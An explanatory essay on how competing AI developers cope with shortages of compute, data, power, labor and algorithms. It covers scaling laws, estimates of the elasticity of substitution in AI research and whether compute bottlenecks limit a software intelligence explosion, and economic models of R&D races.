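# How competing AI developers work around shortages of data, power, chips and ideas

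## The inputs to an AI model and what happens when one runs short

Developers of large AI models need five inputs: computing power from specialised chips, data to learn from, electricity, researchers' labor, and algorithms, the methods by which a computer learns from data. Each input has its own suppliers and pace of growth, so one tends to run short before the others. A developer can then wait, outbid other buyers, manage with less, or substitute something else. The best choice depends on how the inputs work together, on prices, and on what competitors are doing.

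The leading AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek close behind. They compete for customers and capital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, but outside investors still cover most of their spending. The developers also compete for a larger prize, because AI systems already help with AI research. If that help becomes strong enough, a developer with a slight lead in skill could end up with far more capable models than anyone else. The paper's rough calibration suggests that this feedback is too weak for that today, though it seems to be strengthening.

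### What goes into one training run

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. During training, the program predicts each token in a long stream in turn and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error.

That process uses all five inputs. Data supplies the tokens. Researchers devise the algorithms, meaning the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting parameters and the choice of which text to include. Chips do the arithmetic, and electricity runs the chips and everything around them. Only about 40% of a data center's power goes to the graphics processors (GPUs), according to *AI energy use*, an index of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Better algorithms raise algorithmic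 efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. By one measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026.

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the two rules of thumb that most of the field still uses. To process one token, a model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. That is the cost of running it. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N per token, and for a training set of D tokens:

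C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay on lead times, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that training runs achieve about 30% of that in practice, so a thousand H100s would need a little over three weeks. Once trained, Chinchilla uses about 140 billion FLOP for each token it produces, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so a model of any size has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens in service as it did in training.

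Both rules leave out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in a long text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scaling research, includes it in its compute formula as a separate term that grows with sequence length. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, this computation equals the computation done with the parameters once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's internal width. For a model with an internal width of 10,000, that happens at 120,000 tokens, where 2N is half the actual compute.

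Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to experimental runs that never became products. A shortage of chips therefore slows the search for better algorithms as well as the training of the next model.

### How model size and data trade off

Multiplying N by D gives the bill. It does not tell a developer how to split the bill between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

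L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error added by training it on a limited number of tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The constants in the original paper are unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colors of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, and found that the published constants fit them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The published constants imply an optimal ratio of about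 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The refitted constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) imply a ratio of around 20.

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla and three larger imaginary runs come out as follows.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
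| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The differences in loss are small because the starting loss is already close to the floor, E. A loss of 1.974 corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, and E to a choice among about six. The most important comparison is between the two runs of 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Putting all the extra compute into model size lowers the loss to 1.909, while splitting it evenly between size and data lowers it to 1.886. With only 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not get below 1.892.

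These figures are illustrative, and the third decimal place is not reliable. Seven trillion parameters is hundreds of times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the training runs it was fitted to. There is stronger evidence that balancing model size and training data improves performance, because Hoffmann and colleagues tested it directly. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks at a quarter of the size.

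The result also changed which input looked scarce. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that data needs grow very slowly, in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.27, so a hundredfold increase in compute would require about 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the same increase would require ten times as much text.

### The binding input and its price

An input is binding when its shortage limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. In the 7-trillion-parameter run, the binding input is data: 1% more parameters would lower the loss by about 0.00006, while 1% more tokens would lower it by about 0.00028. For Chinchilla, the two gains are nearly equal.

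From this we can calculate what a developer would pay for one more unit, which economists call the shadow price. It is the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same improvement. In the lopsided run, processing 1% more tokens takes 1% more compute, while getting the same gain by adding parameters would take 4.8% more. The developer should pay at most the difference, close to 4% of the run's whole compute bill, for those 14 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's proportions, the shadow price is roughly zero because adding parameters would produce the same gain for about the same compute.

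A power shortage costs a developer much more once the chips have arrived. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), a note from the energy analysts at Enverus, estimates that a year with the chips delivered but no power at the site costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with under $1 million for a year's delay before construction starts. Enverus sells analysis to the energy industry and the range is its own estimate, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would not change the conclusion. A megawatt is worth roughly ten times as much to a developer who has already bought the chips, and at a 100-megawatt site each year of waiting would cost around a billion dollars.

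### Wait, outbid, use less or replace

Some shortages can be fixed almost immediately, while others take years. Epoch AI estimates that renting up to a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data center takes one to two years. It estimates two to three years for a very large power plant and four to five for a new leading-edge chip factory. These times can be shortened, as when xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. A developer that expects a rival to build that fast has less reason to wait.

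A developer that outbids others gets an input sooner but, in the short run, doesn't increase the supply. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, describes AI companies and cloud providers signing three- to five-year supply agreements with memory chip makers. The supply they reserve is unavailable to other buyers. PC and phone makers are close to the limit of what they can pay, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a Taiwanese report on data from the market researcher TrendForce.

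Developers can use less of a scarce input in many ways, from cancelling an experiment to finding a better algorithm. The rebalancing by Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, took some research and then produced a better model with the same compute.

Replacing an input means using more of another to save it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately train small models on far more text than that to reduce the compute needed to run them. According to the loss formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla reaches the same loss of 1.974 if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many. Training takes 30% more compute, but generating each token takes half as much, so total compute is lower once the model has generated about 2.5 trillion tokens. The developer uses more data and training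 compute to save inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model. How easily one input can replace another varies a great deal, and economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution.

Any response a developer picks brings only temporary relief, because another input then becomes the limit. In the loss formula, the total penalty is a sum of two parts, so when one shrinks, the other makes up most of what remains. The limit shifts more abruptly with physical inputs, since chips do nothing without power. Epoch AI describes how the limit changes with the size of investment. Up to about $30 million, a developer needs only to find GPUs to rent. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the limit is power plants, and at $300 billion it is the number of chip factories in the world. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time,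 though it considered four months plausible, and it therefore expected the growth of compute to slow soon. One of its later measures does not show a slowdown yet. According to a September 2026 analysis, the record for the largest AI data center by power capacity doubled every ten months from mid-2024.

Some of the limits that appear later are not on the usual list of inputs. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) reports shortages of skilled labor and equipment, and local opposition that threatens even projects backed by big technology companies. A developer with money, chips and land can therefore still lack permission to build. By Morning Energy's count, voters backed limits on data centers in 44 of 45 local votes in the American elections of November 2026.

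### What was scarce in 2026

PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, currently takes two years to study a large data center or power plant before connecting it, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* (November 2026). Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the problem is delivery more than generation, because the country has the electricity but cannot get it to the sites. Epoch AI goes further, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

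Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory that processors rely on, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply an average price about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, though part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

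High-quality data has no comparable market price, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on it. Demand is easier to estimate. They cite growth in training compute by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, though the evidence after 2024 is thin. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, developers growing at that pace need about twice as much text each year, while the stock of human writing grows far more slowly. Researchers disagree about whether data will become a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite one group that expects better algorithms to get more out of the existing text, and one researcher who thinks most of what is counted as algorithmic progress has come from better data.

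Reliable tasks for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a problem and learns from its score, are even harder to count. A task is useful only if its scoring program rewards the right thing, and Cunningham and colleagues write that the field is only beginning to learn how to build better RL environments. They also note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. Without an equivalent of the loss formula, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many tasks a run ten times larger would need.

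## How far one input can replace another

A developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text, but extra chips can't make up for missing electricity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, captures this difference by measuring how strongly the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes. Two inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

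Economists working on AI have mostly argued about whether research labor, some of which AI systems already do, can replace the compute that researchers use for experiments. If it can, a developer with few chips can keep pace by choosing its experiments better. Otherwise, extra researchers, whether human or AI, mostly wait for chips.

### The CES production function

The standard tool is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With K for research compute and H for research labor, research output F is

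F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The name comes from the assumption that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The share parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. If today's amounts of compute and labor are both set to 1, γ is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. For a developer that has bought the cheapest possible mix, γ also equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75% at the leading AI companies.

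The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, where its limit is the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × H^(1−γ). At σ = 0, output equals whichever input is smaller.

Suppose the shares are equal (γ = 0.5), compute stays fixed and labor rises tenfold. With σ = 0.7, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −0.43. Ten to that power is 0.37, and the average of 0.37 and compute's 1 is 0.69. Raising 0.69 to the outer power, −2.33, gives 2.4, so ten times the labor produces 2.4 times the research. As labor keeps growing, its term shrinks towards zero and the average towards 0.5, so output can never exceed about 5. Other values of σ give very different results:

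| σ | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.833 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.7, the tenfold increase in labor also changes what the developer should buy next. Before the increase, 1% more compute and 1% more labor each added 0.5% to output. Afterward, compute adds 0.73% and labor 0.27%, so compute is becoming the binding input. The loss formula for model size and training text has nearly the same shape, with a σ of about 0.74, so even an infinitely large model could not make up for too little text.

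The share parameter also matters, though people argue about it less. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling drops from 5 to 2.6 if compute's share is two thirds and rises to 13 if it is one third.

When labor doubles, predicted output is nearly the same for every elasticity of substitution (σ) from 0.5 to 2.58. A researcher who has only seen labor double could hardly tell σ = 0.7 from σ = 1, yet at a thousandfold increase the predicted outputs differ by a factor of seven. Most of the disagreement about AI research comes from this gap between the small changes economists can observe and the large ones they want to predict.

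### An estimate from four laboratories

The only direct estimate for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They examine whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips, called a software intelligence explosion. In their model, a σ below 1 rules this out unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which they consider implausible.

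Research output is very hard to measure, so they inferred σ from what the companies bought. A developer that minimizes its costs follows this rule, where w is the cost of an employee and r the price of a unit of compute:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a developer with σ = 2.58 will use six times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute will triple relative to its wage bill. With σ = 0.7 it will use only 1.6 times as much compute per researcher, and its relative spending on compute will fall by about a fifth. The slope of the line relating the compute-to-labor ratio to relative prices is therefore an estimate of σ.

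Whitfill and Wu collected yearly data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their regressions use 27 firm-year observations, although the date ranges they list cover only 25. They compared each company with itself over time so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the result.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58, with a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 after allowing for the guesswork in the data. If that estimate is right, labor and compute are strong substitutes.

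But a unit of compute supports less research as models grow. Researchers may learn nothing about a 2024 model from an experiment that took up a whole cluster in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of their analysis, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the developer's largest training run. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, then multiplied it by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, the constant is 1,000.

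If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that run's size costs twice as much. In the data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies' spending shifted towards compute. If developers could easily have replaced experiments with researchers, their spending would have shifted towards researchers instead. The second regression gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The 95% range runs from about −0.9 to 0.7, so it only just includes the value that economists have found in American manufacturing.

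### Problems with the data

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed a 1:3 ratio of research to training spending for every company in every year. They took the ratio from a report by the news site The Information on OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90% experimental share for OpenAI in the same year, which implies a ratio of 9:1, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

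A constant error of that size would be harmless, since it would only change the regression's intercept. Changes in the ratio over time are more serious, especially for the second estimate, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second regression can't show how developers adjusted that number when the price changed. Only headcount can respond, and the low σ may come largely from the assumption of a fixed ratio.

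The same problem weakens their main argument for the second version. They point out that if the first version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate of σ. But the quantity being explained is research compute per employee, and research compute is training compute divided by three, so adding the control would probably have changed the estimate a great deal whichever version was right.

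The other inputs are uncertain too. The headcounts do not separate researchers from sales or operations staff. The companies' own accounts cover wages at DeepMind until 2023 and at OpenAI until 2018, and job postings and salary websites fill most of the gaps. The price of compute is the rental price of whichever GPU Whitfill and Wu think each company was using. Wages and compute per employee might also rise together for a third reason, such as researchers becoming more productive. Whitfill and Wu checked for this by using local wages for skilled workers, which a single AI company barely affects, to isolate changes in pay that came from outside the company.

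| Version of the test | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, although every row depends on the constant ratio, but it is too generous for raw compute. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it cannot rule out a σ below 1, and the central estimate falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Prices matter this much because σ is a response divided by a price change. If better algorithms make each operation more useful, the effective price of research compute has fallen even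 faster than rental prices, and the same growth in compute per employee implies a lower σ.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues, calls the findings inconclusive. The two versions differ on whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, and the paper says this is unclear.

### Borrowing a number from manufacturing

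Before this estimate existed, the best available figure was a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, estimated in a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite that study in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* and argue that complementarity this strong would be enough to make a software intelligence explosion fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

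They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, since they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and accept that it could be 1 or higher. They also base their case on two broader observations. Of the software fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. And over decades, better programming tools have automated a large part of research work without an explosion in scientific progress.

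*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labor markets in developing economies, cites a later estimate by Oberfield and Raval of 0.5 to 0.7 and notes that it covers traditional capital, not AI. With equal shares, that range puts the ceiling between about 2 and 5.

Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note published by the research group Forethought. He was not sure how they had arrived at "less than an order of magnitude", so he reconstructed the argument from the CES ceiling. He rounded the exponent from −0.43 to −0.4, which raises the ceiling from about 5 to about 6. This ceiling limits the speed of progress but not the total amount, so the explosion dies out only if ideas also get harder to find and research at the capped speed yields less and less.

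A ceiling of 6 would apply even if a developer had unlimited researchers far more capable than any human. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the software. A washing-machine factory offers few comparable savings. His view comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling.

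Davidson's objection about the quality of labor is harder to dismiss. Oberfield and Raval measured what happens when factories have more workers, whereas AI systems may also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than average. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but the CES formula treats all labor as identical, so it cannot represent the effect.

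Davidson also points out that applying these estimates to automated research means extrapolating far beyond the data. Studies of σ typically cover situations in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase labor by several orders of magnitude. The near-identical results for a doubling of labor support his point.

### Do experiments have to be large?

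When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. In that sense, a developer can run more experiments without more chips. Davidson argues that this undermines the idea of a fixed input. The usual answer is that only experiments close to the size of the largest run count. More efficient algorithms do not change the number of those experiments, because developers use the efficiency in the largest run as well.

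Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. Davidson also notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past decade, which has reduced the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving. This historical argument is weaker than it looks, because a leading developer whose research budget grew along with its training runs could have kept its own number of experiments steady while the number in the rest of the world fell.

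Evidence about small experiments suggests that compute is a bottleneck. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago group's finding that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most compute to discover and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that work better at larger scale. A researcher who tests such a change only on a small model may discard it.

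The manufacturing σ of 0.7, if applied to labor and raw compute, is hard to reconcile with how AI companies spend their money. At that σ, compute's share of research spending should have fallen as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, but Ho and Whitfill estimate that it is still around two thirds. A σ well below 1 fits the spending much better if experiments have to grow with the models, so anyone who applies the manufacturing figure to AI should also argue that large experiments are necessary.

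### Is CES the right formula?

Davidson notes that economists use CES mainly because it has convenient mathematical properties. Nobody has tested it over the range that automated research would require. σ could be high while researchers still have wasteful experiments to cut, then fall once they have cut them. The formula would then overstate or understate the gains from extra labor, depending on the stage at which σ was estimated.

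With σ below 1, CES also implies that the scarcest input limits output. Davidson compares this to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He proposes instead that AI can improve by several routes and that only one has to work. Besides small experiments, he mentions better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and data that models help to produce. Each route would have its own σ, and developers would choose the one with the most favorable value. The argument assumes that at least one route can improve AI substantially without much compute.

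CES also covers only one period. It describes how much research a given mix of people and chips produces, but not how this year's discoveries make next year's chips and researchers more productive. Whitfill and Wu handle this by placing CES inside a larger model of how algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula, writing that it is not obvious how human researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute combine. To judge whether progress is accelerating now, they only need to know how much a small improvement in AI raises research output today, which they think developers could measure directly. However, that measurement would not show when compute will become the limit.

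Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says where it falls in that range matters little until AI labor exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. The difference seems to begin earlier under his own formula, in which a thousandfold increase in labor yields 10 times the research at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

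### The short run and the long run

Substitution is usually easier given more time. A data center with a fixed power connection cannot run additional chips next month, but within a few years its owner can install chips that do more computation with the same electricity. Whole economies show the same pattern. Short-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital tend to be below 1, while a σ of 1 fits long-run growth fairly well, in which capital's share of income is roughly stable.

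Davidson takes an explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who suggested in 2003 that firms with a sudden surplus of workers at first lack the machines to employ them well, but later invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Similarly, if a developer suddenly had millions of AI researchers, most would at first compete for the same chips. Over time, the developer could reorganize its research to use the extra labor, for instance by analyzing every experiment far more thoroughly.

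*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models another way the division of work can change. AI research consists of many complementary tasks, with a σ between 0 and 1, and some of them can only be done by humans. As AI improves, it can do more of the tasks, so AI labor can replace human labor more easily even though the tasks remain just as complementary. The model leaves out experimental compute, which the paper says could be a strong complement to labor.

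It is uncertain how long the long run takes to arrive. In an ordinary industry it may take decades. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks, in which case the low short-run σ would hardly matter. That seems optimistic, because new research methods have to be tested on the same scarce chips. Ho and Whitfill add that experiments take time to finish and that some discoveries have to come before others, so even an infinite number of excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes.

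### How developers could measure it

Further analysis of existing data is unlikely to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would directly address the dispute about near-frontier experiments, but it needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

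Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly giving some teams more labor and others more experimental compute. Because this is expensive, they suggest two cheaper alternatives. Developers could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor or, cheaper still, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

Under the CES formula with equal shares and σ = 0, doubling either input alone would add nothing to output, while doubling both would double it. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, doubling either one alone would add 50%. Such a survey could therefore detect a σ near zero, the value that Whitfill and Wu found for near-frontier experiments. It could not distinguish 0.7 from 1, because no manager could guess precisely enough to tell a gain of 38% from one of 41%.

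An experiment with AI labor could do much better. A developer cannot hire a hundred times as many researchers for one team, but it can run a hundred times as many copies of a research agent. If the agents did all of the team's research labor, this increase would multiply output by 3.7 with a σ of 0.7 and by ten with a σ of 1. Even a crude measure of research progress should detect that difference. The developer would have to supply the agents' inference compute on top of the team's experiment budget, because otherwise the extra labor would use up the compute that the experiment is supposed to hold fixed.

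## How competition changes the choice of substitute

The elasticity of substitution doesn't measure how soon a substitute arrives. Some substitutes cost more than the scarce input and are worth buying only because they arrive sooner. A developer with a close rival may buy one of these when a developer without competitors would wait for the scarce input.

### The break-even condition

The economist Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, treats the timing of a research project as an investment problem. A project that finishes at time T costs C(T), and finishing sooner costs more. From then until a horizon H it brings in v(t) per unit of time, discounted at an interest rate r. The best T gives the largest value of

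∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H.

Finishing a month earlier adds a month of income and raises the cost, so a developer should speed up until the last month saved costs as much as it brings in. For a choice between two substitutes, ignoring interest, the faster one pays if

extra cost < value of a month's earlier arrival × months saved.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on whether the horizon H is fixed. Suppose a model will bring in $1 billion over a year of sales. If it would sell for a full year whenever it came out, a month's delay would only postpone the income, which at 10% interest costs about $8 million. If a rival's next model will make it obsolete on a fixed date, the same delay loses a month of sales, or about $83 million. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, 2026) models this obsolescence. Customers care about how capable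 a model is relative to the alternatives, so one developer's advance lowers the value of its rivals' existing models.

A developer with rivals also faces a loss, D, if it arrives second. If saving m months raises its chance of arriving first by q, each month saved is worth v + q × D/m, where v is monthly income.

An example with invented numbers shows how much competition can change the decision. A developer can get the training tasks it needs in 12 months, or in 6 months for an extra $240 million. Its model will earn $25 million a month, and the developer would lose $200 million if a rival released first.

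| Rival | Increase in chance of arriving first | Value of a month | Value of six months | Pay $240 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $25 million | $150 million | No |
| Arrives in month 9 | 100 points | $58 million | $350 million | Yes |
| Arrives in month 5 | 0 | $25 million | $150 million | No |
| Evenly matched, with the same two options | 50 points | $42 million | $250 million | Yes |

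Speed has extra value only if it can change the order of arrival. A rival who arrives in month 5 therefore doesn't affect the decision, because the developer would be second either way.

The size of D depends on what the leader takes from other developers. Customers may switch to the leader and sign long contracts, and investors and staff may follow. In Zhang's model, feedback from users also improves the leader's product, and the market tips towards a single winner if this data accumulates faster than it goes stale. However, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that usage is becoming more dispersed across developers, which suggests that a developer that arrives second is at a disadvantage but can still compete.

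Competition can also lower v, because rivals force down prices. *Power Couple?* (2026), which models AI growth and energy investment, implies that a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand its computing power when profits are highly concentrated, even if it must use carbon-intensive electricity. A monopolist may therefore pay more for a fast substitute than a developer that expects a price war.

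### The rising price of speed

Scherer and Merton Peck argued in 1962 that, beyond a certain point, finishing a project sooner costs more. Each extra worker adds less, teams start later steps before they have all the results from earlier tests, and managers fund several approaches at once in case some fail.

Scherer retells an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will work. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes 20 months. Otherwise finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

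| Strategy | Cost | Months | Cost of each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $0.5 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $0.6 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $2.2 million |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 | $4.8 million |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one and finishing it whatever the tests show, which would cost $90 million and take 58 months. Beyond two prototypes, each further month saved costs more. Nelson assumed that saving a month was worth $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. If a rival raised that value to $2.5 million, four would be best.

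Extra spending can shorten the project only up to a point. Even with a hundred prototypes, it would take 40 months, because testing takes 20 months and finishing the best design takes another 20.

### When rivals speed up and when they give up

Scherer's *Research and Development Resource Allocation Under Rivalry* (1967) added competitors to the trade-off between time and cost. Later economists treated the date of discovery as random, and their conclusions depended on a seemingly minor assumption about when firms pay for research.

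*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm spends a lump sum at the start, and a larger sum gives it a better chance of making the discovery at any moment. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Once there are at least two firms, additional rivals make each one spend less, because an extra dollar is less likely to win the prize. Discovery still comes sooner, since more firms are searching.

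Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that most of the costs continue until somebody wins. In their model, more rivals make each firm spend faster. A firm with few rivals can go slowly because the prize will probably still be available next month. If it has many rivals, one of them may win before then, though the firm can then stop paying.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the prize is $100 million, the interest rate is 10%, there are no fixed costs, and a firm that spends x million dollars has an annual discovery rate of 0.1 × √x. These numbers are invented too.

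| Number of firms | Loury: each firm's lump sum | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: each firm's annual spending | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.3 million | 1.4 years | $12.9 million | 1.4 years |
| 4 | $8.9 million | 0.8 years | $18.7 million | 0.6 years |

The models differ less than they appear to. In Lee and Wilde's version, each firm spends 45% faster when there are four firms than when there are two, but the race is so much shorter that each firm's average total spending falls from about $18 million to $11 million.

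AI developers have both kinds of cost. Buying chips or signing a five-year supply agreement is like Loury's lump sum, while salaries and rented GPUs are closer to Lee and Wilde's continuing costs. More rivals could therefore make a developer warier of long commitments but quicker to spend on things it can cancel.

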